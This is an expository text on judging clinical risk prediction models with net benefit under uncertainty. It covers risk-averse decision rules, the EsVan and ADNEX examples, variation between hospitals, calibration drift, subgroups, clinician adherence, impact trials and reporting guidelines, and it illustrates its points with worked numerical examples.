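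Rank-dependent utility, which economists developed for gambles in general, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst ones more weight than their probabilities. A simple version draws two values at random from the posterior, keeps the worse one, and averages the result over many such draws. For the hospital's gain, this average is about 0.0009, so the hospital would adopt the model. With the worst of three values, the average would be slightly negative and the hospital would wait.

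Smith (2023), in *Considering Risk Aversion in Economic Evaluation*, applies rank-dependent weights to decision trees for treatments. In the worked example, surgery has an expected net benefit of $13,795 and medical treatment $11,370. Weighting changes these to $9,203 and $9,282, so medical treatment then has the slightly higher value. The reversal requires very strong weighting, with nearly nine-tenths of the weight in each arm on a single outcome. Smith sets the weighting parameter to 0.25, where 1 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at about 0.6 for gains in their 1992 experiments.

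For the hospital's model, the rules give these decisions:

| Rule | Designed for | No running cost | Cost of 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected net benefit | Any decision | Adopt | Adopt |
| Lowest expected regret | Risk models | Adopt | Adopt |
| Loss-adjusted expected value | Treatments | Adopt | Treat everyone, narrowly |
| Worse of two draws | Gambles in general | Adopt | Treat everyone |
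| 95% probability of a gain | Any comparison | Treat everyone | Treat everyone |

Without a running cost, only the 95% rule favors waiting. Including one leaves the strategies nearly tied, so the attitude to risk matters much more. A hospital with limited time should probably work out the running cost before debating how risk-averse to be.

### Whether a public body should be risk-averse

According to a familiar argument in economics, a body that makes many uncertain decisions can be risk-neutral because good and bad results average out. Ades and colleagues accept this for a national agency that decides which treatments to pay for. They consider risk aversion appropriate when costs or benefits fall on individuals and can't be transferred, or when the payer's budget is limited. They point out that a guideline panel typically makes a one-time decision, even if its guideline applies to many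 patients.

Applying a single decision to many patients doesn't make it safer, because if the model is worse than treating everyone, it is worse across all of them. Over 20,000 patients, the hospital's model has an expected gain of 58 net true positives. Luck in which patients fall ill and which cases the model misses gives a standard deviation of about 16, while uncertainty about the model's true accuracy gives one of 74. With 200,000 patients, the expected gain would be 580. The standard deviation due to luck would be only about 51, but the standard deviation due to uncertainty about the model would be 740.

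A panel that puts one model into every hospital in the country concentrates its risk, but that is a reason for risk aversion only if a loss ten times as large is more than ten times as bad. It might be if a national failure made doctors distrust other, better models. If the total harm is the sum of the harms to individual patients, using the model on ten times as many patients multiplies both the possible loss and the possible gain by ten, and the decision stays the same.

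The point about individuals is stronger, but it isn't a reason to wait for more data. The 300 patients per 1,000 whom the model spares unnecessary treatment can't compensate the 12 whose disease it misses, and this would be equally true if the hospital knew the model's net benefit exactly. Someone who thinks the 12 deserve more weight should use a lower risk threshold.

Ades and colleagues note that, under NICE's manual, the health service should generally be risk-averse and pay less for an uncertain technology. But a committee may do the opposite and pay more than usual for a technology that treats a rare disease, where better evidence is unlikely. They also cite evidence that patients and doctors are risk-averse about health decisions, and argue that risk-averse guidelines would bring policy closer to what patients want. However, people in very poor health often prefer to gamble, and Ades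 and colleagues accept that their rule may not suit life-threatening conditions.

Doctors' attitudes to risk affect the result even if the public body is risk-neutral. Smith points out that when doctors stick to the standard treatment, the health system pays for the new technology and misses its benefits. Smith suggests compensating doctors for the risk they feel they are taking, but concedes that this could overpay them. A hospital could instead measure how often its doctors would follow the model and lower its estimate of the expected gain accordingly.

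### Approval with research or only in research

Health agencies can act on a promising but uncertain technology in two ways. Approval with research lets everyone use it while investigators collect more data. Approval only in research restricts it to study patients until the results are available. Cruz and Korthauer describe the first as relatively risk-neutral and the second as more risk-averse. They add that approval with research isn't always suitable for risk models, so an uncertain gain may not justify adoption even with a further study planned.

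They say that approval only in research may be necessary in two circumstances, when there are large irrecoverable costs and when research would stop after approval. A risk-neutral agency would also choose it in either circumstance, so an agency's choice between the two policies is poor evidence of its attitude to risk.

The two policies yield very different amounts of data when a hospital can confirm the disease only in patients it treats. With approval only in research, the hospital might keep treating all 2,000 of its patients each year and find all of the roughly 24 cases that the model would have missed. With approval alongside research, it could follow the model but treat a random tenth of the patients below the threshold. It would then keep 90% of the expected gain but find only two or three of the missed cases a year. At that rate, it would take many years to learn whether the model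 misses 12% or 16% of cases.

The hospital can choose any fraction between these extremes. With a larger sample, it gives up more of the expected gain now but can correct the decision sooner if the model is harmful. A high *k* makes the larger sample more attractive.

### Antibiotics for children with fever

Cruz and Korthauer's real-world example of risk aversion is the EsVan models, which predict bloodstream infection in children with cancer who have a fever but no severe shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells. According to Vanderbilt Health, a precautionary antibiotic used to be standard practice for these children at the hospital where researchers developed the models. The hospital then began using the models to decide who could go home without one. Under the study's protocol, a predicted risk below 10% meant no antibiotics. Cruz and Korthauer report that 176 of 834 low-risk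 patients (21%) still received intravenous antibiotics, because of the doctor's judgement or safety triggers in the protocol. They see the criteria for overriding a low-risk prediction as consistent with risk-averse adoption.

The 834 are episodes of fever, not separate children. The ASCO Post's *Use of Risk Prediction Model for Bloodstream Infection in Febrile Pediatric Patients* reports that 331 patients had 937 episodes and that doctors used the models in only 755 of those episodes, so in some of the 176 the doctor may never have seen a prediction. Outside pressure may also have played a part. Vanderbilt Health reports that doctors gave some children antibiotics before the blood count was back because they were trying to meet a criterion in the U.S. News hospital rankings.

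Vanderbilt Health reports 16 bloodstream infections among the 834 low-risk episodes, or 1.9%. If the 176 treated episodes had the same rate, they included about 3 infections and 173 unnecessary treatments. At the 10% threshold, treating them had a net value of about 3 − 173/9, or −16 true positives. Even if all 16 infections had been among the 176, the rate would have been only 9.1%, still below the threshold. So treating the whole group can't have been worthwhile for someone who accepts a 10% threshold, although treating some of the sickest children in it may have been.

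Many doctors and parents would not accept that threshold for children with cancer who have a tube in a large vein, because it counts one untreated infection as no worse than nine unnecessary courses of antibiotics. At a threshold of 5%, treating the 176 would have been worthwhile if they included at least 9 of the 16 infections. At thresholds below 1.9%, it would have been worthwhile even if the doctors had chosen them at random.

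The same explanation fits the hospitals that treat everyone. *Prospective External Validation of the Esbenshade Vanderbilt Models* (Zhao et al., 2024) tested the models at several centers. Of 2,565 episodes, 4.7% involved a bloodstream infection, and doctors initially withheld antibiotics in only 14.9%. Treating everyone is better than treating no one only at thresholds below 4.7%, so doctors who treat everyone may simply have a low threshold. They could be certain of the model's accuracy and still give antibiotics to a child with a predicted risk of 6%.

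The 21% is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion about adopting a model. The hospital had already adopted it, and in about four out of five low-risk episodes the child received no intravenous antibiotics at the first visit. The ASCO Post reported that delayed antibiotics caused no deaths or sudden deteriorations, but the low-risk group had only 16 infections, too few to rule out a rare disaster.

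Doctors' freedom to overrule a model also changes the risk of adopting it. Suppose doctors at the hospital in the running example still treated 21% of the patients below the threshold, about 66 of the 312. If they chose these patients at random, the model's gain over treating everyone would fall by 21%, and so would the loss if the model were harmful. If the 66 included at least 4 of the 12 cases the model misses, the doctors and the model together would have a higher net benefit than the model alone.

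## What one validation sample cannot show

The hospital's 80% probability that its model is better than treating everyone is based on 1,000 patients from one place and one period. The posterior accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but it applies to future patients only if the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These may differ at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later.

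Suppose a larger study of 3,000 patients at the hospital found a gain of 0.005 over treating everyone, with a standard deviation of about 0.0021. P(best) would be 99%. Suppose also that the model's true gain varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.005. The difference in true gain between any two hospitals then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005, or 0.0071, more than three times the sampling error. If a second hospital has only the first one's results to go on, the probability that the model is its best strategy is about 75%. Testing a million patients at the first hospital would raise this only to 76%. Testing the model at 20 hospitals and finding the same average gain would raise it to about 84%. Adding more hospitals would not raise it further, because roughly one hospital in six would do better by treating everyone.

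A model's measured accuracy at new hospitals also depends on which hospitals the researchers choose. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) tests predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care. The researchers ranked 206 hospitals by how far their average stay, on a logarithmic scale, was from the overall average. They tested the models on the 20 furthest from it and trained them on the next 10. The results therefore apply to unusual hospitals and do not estimate how accurate the predictions would be at a typical one.

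### Variation between hospitals

Measuring this variation takes data from several hospitals. The model that Wynants and colleagues set out in *Random-effects meta-analysis of the clinical utility of tests and prediction models* gives every hospital its own prevalence (*p*), sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), and lets the three vary together. In the usual notation for such models, hospital *j* has

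(logit *p*ⱼ, logit Seⱼ, logit Spⱼ) ~ Normal(*μ*, Σ)

The logit of *x* is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The three averages are in *μ*, and the matrix Σ describes how widely each quantity varies across hospitals and how strongly they vary together. To make a prediction for a new hospital, the software draws *μ* and Σ from their posterior, then draws one set of *p*, Se and Sp from the normal distribution they define. The model's P(useful) for a new hospital is the share of draws in which it is useful. A hospital that knows its prevalence can fix *p* at that value.

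*Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* had earlier proposed predictions of this kind for accuracy alone. In one of its examples, a test had only a 19% probability of both sensitivity and specificity above 80% in a new population.

Wynants and colleagues summarize their two examples in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018), a collection of conference abstracts. For ear thermometers used to detect fever in children, the probability of being useful in a new setting ranged from almost zero to over 90%, depending on the exchange rate. For LR2, an ovarian cancer model, the probability was 75% in a setting where 35% of patients had cancer and 100% where 15% did. They attribute the effect of prevalence to miscalibration and differences in the mix of patients.

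Simple arithmetic also plays a part. A model's gain over treating everyone is

*w* × Sp × (1 − *p*) − (1 − Se) × *p*

The first term is the benefit of sparing healthy patients, and the second is the harm of missing cases. As prevalence rises, there are fewer patients to spare and more cases to miss. With the example hospital's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33%, the gain falls from 0.0107 at a prevalence of 5% to 0.0038 at 10%, zero at 12.8% and −0.0031 at 15%. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* therefore recommends adjusting net benefit for the difference in average risk between the study's patients and those on whom the model will be used.

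That adjustment isn't enough if accuracy changes too. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* found that where cancer was more common, ADNEX tended to have a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity. Three invented hospitals that follow this pattern show what it does at the 10% threshold:

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | NB, ADNEX | NB, treat all | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
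| 15% | 90% | 82% | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| 33% | 93% | 77% | 0.290 | 0.256 | 0.034 |
| 65% | 98% | 60% | 0.621 | 0.611 | 0.010 |

Net benefit ranges from 0.118 to 0.621 for ADNEX and from 0.056 to 0.611 for treating everyone. The ranges overlap almost completely, yet ADNEX has the higher net benefit at every hospital. The joint model matters because an analyst who let prevalence, sensitivity and specificity vary independently might combine the third hospital's prevalence with the second's sensitivity and specificity, which gives a gain of −0.016 and makes ADNEX look harmful.

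This is how Barreñada and colleagues could find a 96% probability that ADNEX would be useful in a new center and only 15% for the older RMI score, even though the 95% prediction intervals for net benefit were 0.05 to 0.70 for ADNEX and 0.02 to 0.60 for the RMI. The interval for relative utility, the gain over the better default divided by the gain a perfect model would achieve, is more informative. For ADNEX it runs from −0.11 to 0.77, so only a small part lies below zero. The interval they print for the RMI, −1.30 to −0.37, repeats the credible interval for the average. It can't be the prediction interval, because a 15% chance of being useful requires part of that interval to lie above zero.

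A "new center" in these analyses means one that resembles the centers in the data. Of the 47 studies in the ADNEX review, 35 took place in oncology centers and only two exclusively in non-oncology centers. The review's 95% probability that ADNEX would beat the default strategies in a new center is therefore less trustworthy for a small clinic than for a cancer hospital. When the reviewers kept only studies at low risk of bias, that probability fell to 89%, which raises the chance that a new center would be better off with a default strategy from 5% to 11%. Only two studies qualified, so the lower figure is uncertain.

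A hospital with its own data can use results from other hospitals as a prior. Suppose 20 other hospitals had an average gain of 0.005, with the same spread of 0.005 between them. Combining this prior with the Bayesian bootstrap analysis of the example hospital's 1,000 patients would raise the probability that its model beats treating everyone from 85% to about 92%.

### Calibration in a new setting

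Miscalibration changes net benefit only if it puts patients on the wrong side of the threshold. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a heart attack model on 38,642 patients after developing it on 2,188 others from the same trial. The model predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly, but its calibration slope was 0.72, where 1 is ideal, so its predictions were too extreme. They were accurate up to a risk of about 15% and too high above 20%. This would do no harm at a 2% threshold, but a doctor using a 30% threshold would treat some patients whose true risk was below 30%.

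Hoessly explains an earlier proof that following a well-calibrated model can't be worse in expectation than treating everyone or no one. Calibration here means that, for every predicted risk, the share of patients who turn out to have the disease equals that risk. Recalibrating a model on a hospital's own patients therefore helps protect against harm, though the recalibrated model may still add very little. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that calibration commonly differs between centers and gives a way to draw a curve for each center, with an interval for how much the curves vary.

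A model's ranking of patients sometimes fails in new data. In the same collection of abstracts as Wynants and colleagues, Al-Rubaie and colleagues tested a model for early-onset pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, on 4,510 women from earlier trials. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 55% when 10% of unaffected women tested positive. In the new data, the AUC was 0.55 and the sensitivity 20%. At a threshold of 0.7%, the lower sensitivity cuts the net benefit from about 23 true positives per 10,000 women to about 4. Only 25 women had the condition, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but even the upper end of the interval for sensitivity was 39%, below the 55% first reported.

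ADNEX also performed worse in routine care than in the studies that established it. *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* tested it prospectively in Danish gynecology departments. The AUC was 0.88 in ordinary centers and 0.85 in the specialist center, compared with 0.93 in the meta-analysis. The 0.85 is at the very bottom of the range the meta-analysis predicted for a new center. ADNEX also slightly underestimated risks between about 5% and 20%. That range includes the usual 10% threshold, so some women who should go to an oncology center would fall just below it.

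These findings are a reason to expect less from ADNEX in practice, but they don't justify going back to the RMI, whose AUC was even lower (0.76 and 0.79). A lower AUC also doesn't prove that fewer women benefit. The Danish study measured predictions, not benefit to patients, and a fall in AUC from 0.93 to 0.85 could reduce net benefit a lot at one threshold and hardly at all at another.

The Wynants model can account for miscalibration, because miscalibration changes sensitivity and specificity at the threshold. But it can estimate how often calibration fails only if its data include hospitals where it did fail. If those hospitals never published their results, the prediction for a new hospital will be too optimistic.

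### Drift over time

A change over time within one hospital has the same effect as moving the model to another hospital. If prevalence at the example hospital rose from 10% to 13% while the model's accuracy stayed the same, using the model would become slightly worse than treating everyone. The best COLOFIT cut-off in Oxfordshire changed by more than 30% in relative terms within a few years.

The analyst can allow for drift by giving old patients less weight. If each of the 1,000 patients counts as half a patient, the posterior widens, the flat prior has more influence, and the probability that the model is useful falls from 80% to about 68%. The sample cannot show whether a half is the right weight, so the hospital has to judge how fast its patients, tests and treatments are changing, and then check that judgment.

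A rise in prevalence is much easier to detect than a rise in missed cases. With 2,000 patients a year, an increase in prevalence from 10% to 13% is more than four times the sampling error after one year, if the hospital learns every patient's diagnosis. An increase in missed cases from 12% to 16% would also eliminate the gain, but detecting it with 80% power takes about 560 patients with the disease, or nearly three years of complete data. A hospital that tracks only the number of alerts and the overall disease rate could miss this increase altogether.

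### Patients the sample left out

Validation studies often exclude patients with incomplete records. Of the 63 tests of ADNEX in the review, 85% left some participants out of the analysis. The patients with missing values tended to be those whose tumors looked benign to the examiner, presumably because nobody saw a need for the blood test.

Suppose the hospital in the running example had excluded 250 patients who looked well, of whom 5 had the disease. The model would have flagged 3 of those 5 and put 185 of the 245 patients without the disease below the treatment threshold. Including all 250 raises the model's gain in net benefit over treating everyone from 0.0038 to 0.0092, because the model is especially good at sparing patients who look well from treatment. Excluding them would have hidden most of this gain. If the excluded patients had instead been too ill to wait for the test, the exclusion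 could have overstated the gain.

Statisticians usually handle missing values by imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the rest of the record. An analyst can do this within the posterior draws, so the extra uncertainty carries through to net benefit. Imputation can't supply data on patients who never entered the database. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a research database that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model there can't show how it performs in younger or older people, however large the sample.

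Even a complete sample can hide a group for whom the best strategy is different. The hospital's 1,000 patients might divide like this:

| | Patients | Cases | Cases missed | Healthy patients spared | Net gain over treat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 700 | 40 | 3 | 255 | 10.4 true positives |
| Older | 300 | 60 | 9 | 45 | −6.6 true positives |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 300 | 3.8 true positives |

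Among older patients whose predicted risk is below the 5% threshold, 9 in 54 (17%) have the disease, so withholding treatment from them is a mistake. The hospital should use the model for younger patients and treat all the older ones, which would almost triple the gain. The hospital's 80% is only the probability that one policy for everybody is better than another, and treating the two age groups differently is better than both.

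Subgroup results are easy to misuse, even though adding them to the posterior is simple. An analyst who tries 20 ways of dividing the patients will probably find, by chance, a group that seems to be harmed. A hierarchical model reduces this risk by pulling each group's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the group is small, as the hospital model does for hospitals.

### Uncertainty about one patient's risk

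A model's predictions for individual patients are uncertain too, because a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue for reporting this uncertainty. For example, CRASH, a model of outcomes after serious head injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. In simulations, models developed on small samples could give the same person almost any risk between 0 and 100%.

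Uncertainty in a model's predictions for individuals should not be added to the uncertainty in its net benefit. An external validation tests the finished model, so any errors in its predictions have already reduced its true positives or increased its false positives. A model with very uncertain predictions for individuals can have a precisely known net benefit, which will probably be low.

Uncertainty in the risk estimate matters more for the decision about a single patient. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the patient's risk distribution lies on each side of the threshold, and looking for more information if the split is inconclusive, for example 60% to 40%. But the split shouldn't determine the treatment. Suppose the model's equation gives a patient a risk of 4.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 24%. If the distribution is normal on the logit scale, 56% of it is below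 the 5% threshold. But the long upper tail raises the mean to 6.4%, and the expected benefit of treatment depends on the mean. A risk-neutral doctor would therefore treat this patient, even though the equation's estimate and most of the distribution are below the threshold. For this reason, Riley and colleagues prefer the mean of the distribution to the single figure from a fixed equation.

Wide intervals are most common for patients with unusual characteristics and for groups with few patients in the development data. A hospital can therefore use them to see where to expect the model to fail, before it has enough local cases to measure the failure.

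### Several thresholds or several actions

Net benefit is calculated for one action and one threshold at a time. A doctor who learns a patient's risk of heart disease may recommend exercise, prescribe a statin, or arrange more frequent checks, and each has its own threshold. Thresholds for the same drug also differ between patients. A statin is more dangerous for a patient with liver disease, so the risk of heart disease that justifies prescribing one should be higher.

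*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) shows why net benefits from different decisions need to be weighted before they are added. A true positive for statins isn't worth the same as one for a lifestyle program. If the program prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much. A model that gained 4 true positives per 1,000 patients on the statin decision and lost 6 on the lifestyle decision would have a total of −2 if both counted equally, but +1 with the correct weights.

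For a whole range of actions, they replace the sum with an integral:

NB (continuous) = ∫ *ω*(*t*) × [TP(*t*)/*t* − FP(*t*)/(1 − *t*)] d*t*

TP(*t*) and FP(*t*) are the true and false positives per patient at threshold *t*. The weight *ω*(*t*) describes how much is at stake there. If a true positive brings a benefit *B* and a false positive does harm *H*, then

*ω* = 1 / (1/*B* + 1/*H*)

This weight depends more on the smaller of the potential gain and the potential loss, so decisions with little to gain or little to lose count for little. In their example, half the population has a threshold of 10% and a trivial decision to make, while the other half has a threshold of 11% and a life-or-death one. An average that weighted the halves equally would be meaningless.

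Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the method on data from the Framingham Heart Study. At the 10% threshold for statins, a simple policy based on four warning signs did slightly better than a small regression model, with 6.7 net true positives per 100 people against 6.5. At the lower thresholds for lifestyle advice and monitoring, the two were level at 7.3. The full model did better than both in each case. The extra work changed little in this example, and they say that a decision curve is enough when one model is clearly best across the range of thresholds.

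Their confidence intervals reflect only sampling uncertainty, not uncertainty about the weights. A Bayesian analyst could also give the weights a prior distribution, based on what doctors and patients say about benefits and harms. The Bayesian bootstrap would suit this calculation. Because bayesDCA draws separately at each threshold, the errors in its draws would partly cancel in the integral and make the result look too certain.

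### When doctors start using the model

An analyst can include uncertainty about each of the gaps described so far in the posterior, given data from enough hospitals or a defensible prior. But the validation records cannot show how the model would affect doctors, because they come from patients whose doctors had never seen its predictions.

Doctors may ignore a risk model. In another abstract from the *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* collection, Shields and colleagues studied 1,285 referrals for genetic testing for a rare form of diabetes. A free calculator estimates each patient's probability of having it, but doctors reported using the calculator for only 48% of the referrals. Of those referrals, 33% tested positive, compared with 25% of the rest. Some of that difference may arise because doctors who use the calculator differ from those who don't.

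In the running example, the hospital's model raises 688 alerts per 1,000 patients. If doctors overlook a random 7% of them and leave those patients untreated, the model's net benefit falls from 0.0564 to about 0.0525. That would reverse the decision, because treating everyone, which doesn't depend on alerts, has a slightly higher net benefit.

Following the model too closely can also reduce net benefit. Suppose that doctors using their own judgement would treat 30 of the 312 patients below the threshold, and that 4 of the 30 have the disease. Treating these 30 would add 0.0026 to the model's net benefit, almost as much as the model's expected gain over treating everyone. Doctors who take a low prediction as an instruction not to treat would lose that benefit. The validation sample gives the same 0.0564 whether or not doctors treat these patients.

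The hospital could put a prior on how often doctors will follow the model's advice, but it can learn the true rate only by letting them use the model. It may also find effects unrelated to classification, such as the rise in hospital admissions among patients of general practices that received a risk tool.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Once a model guides treatment, new patient data can make it look worse than it is, especially if the treatment works well. Suppose the hospital's model predicts a heart attack within a year, and treating patients above the threshold prevents half of their heart attacks. Of these 688 patients, 88 would have had a heart attack without treatment, but only 44 now do. The observed rate is 6.4% instead of 12.8%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the treatment prevented three-quarters of the heart attacks, the rate would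 be 3.2%, lower than among the untreated patients below the threshold. An analyst who ignored the effect of treatment would calculate a negative net benefit from these records.

Updating the model on such data could harm patients. The updated model would predict a lower risk for patients of this kind because they rarely had heart attacks, and doctors might then stop the treatment that was protecting them.

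Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a true positive as a treated person who would have had the event without treatment. Nobody can directly observe who these people are. If the hospital has good evidence from drug trials that treatment halves the risk, it can estimate how many events treatment prevented and include the uncertainty about the drug's effect in the posterior. Without such evidence, it needs a comparison group whose treatment does not depend on the model.

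### What trials and monitoring can add

An impact trial compares care with the model to care without it. Researchers usually randomize whole hospitals or practices, because a doctor who has used the model for one patient may treat the next one differently even without it. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals eventually get the model, but they start at different times in a random order.

Evidence of how risk models affect care is scarce. In a 2018 abstract, Grigore and colleagues reviewed two sets of cancer risk tools that British general practitioners could already use. Most of the QCancer models had performed well in external validation, but the reviewers found no study of their effect on care. The Risk Assessment Tools had not been externally validated, but two studies had examined their effect. One suggested faster referrals and investigations, and the other suggested no change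 in the time to diagnosis.

Sample size is one obstacle to running a trial. To confirm the hospital's gain of 0.0038 in net benefit over treating everyone, a validation study needs about 7,000 patients for 80% power, because it compares both strategies on the same people. A trial would need about 100,000 in each arm because the arms contain different people, and more if it randomized whole hospitals. Few models will ever have a trial large enough to detect a difference this small.

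A smaller trial can still provide the evidence missing from validation. If the model works as intended, the share of patients treated should fall from 100% to about 69%, a change that a trial of a few hundred patients could easily detect. The trial would also show how often doctors overrule the model and whether they order extra tests. The hospital can then combine these results with the accuracy measured in the validation study to get a posterior for the policy doctors actually follow. Rare harms need longer monitoring, including definitive tests for a random sample of patients who go untreated under the model.

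### What reporting guidelines ask for

Under current guidelines, researchers should report more than an AUC. TRIPOD is the main checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, and its TRIPOD+AI version also covers machine learning. According to Hoessly, the original TRIPOD mentioned net benefit only implicitly. TRIPOD+AI and the versions for multicenter data and systematic reviews recommend or at least mention it.

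*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) includes a completed checklist on which researchers have to specify the measures they used to evaluate a model, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. They also have to describe whether and how they measured variation between hospitals or countries. But they need to report that variation only "if examined", so a study at a single hospital can satisfy the item without any information about other hospitals.

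In their 2024 guidance, Riley and colleagues say that if a model is meant to guide treatment, researchers should evaluate its clinical usefulness, for example with net benefit and decision curves, in data that represent the patients and setting where doctors will use it. Researchers should also check its predictive performance in important subgroups.

The checklist items on utility and variation don't require P(useful), the expected value of perfect information or an interval for the gain over current practice. Studies often fail to meet even the basic requirements. Only 11% of the ADNEX validations reported performance measures with confidence intervals, as TRIPOD requires, and only 4 of the 47 studies assessed calibration.
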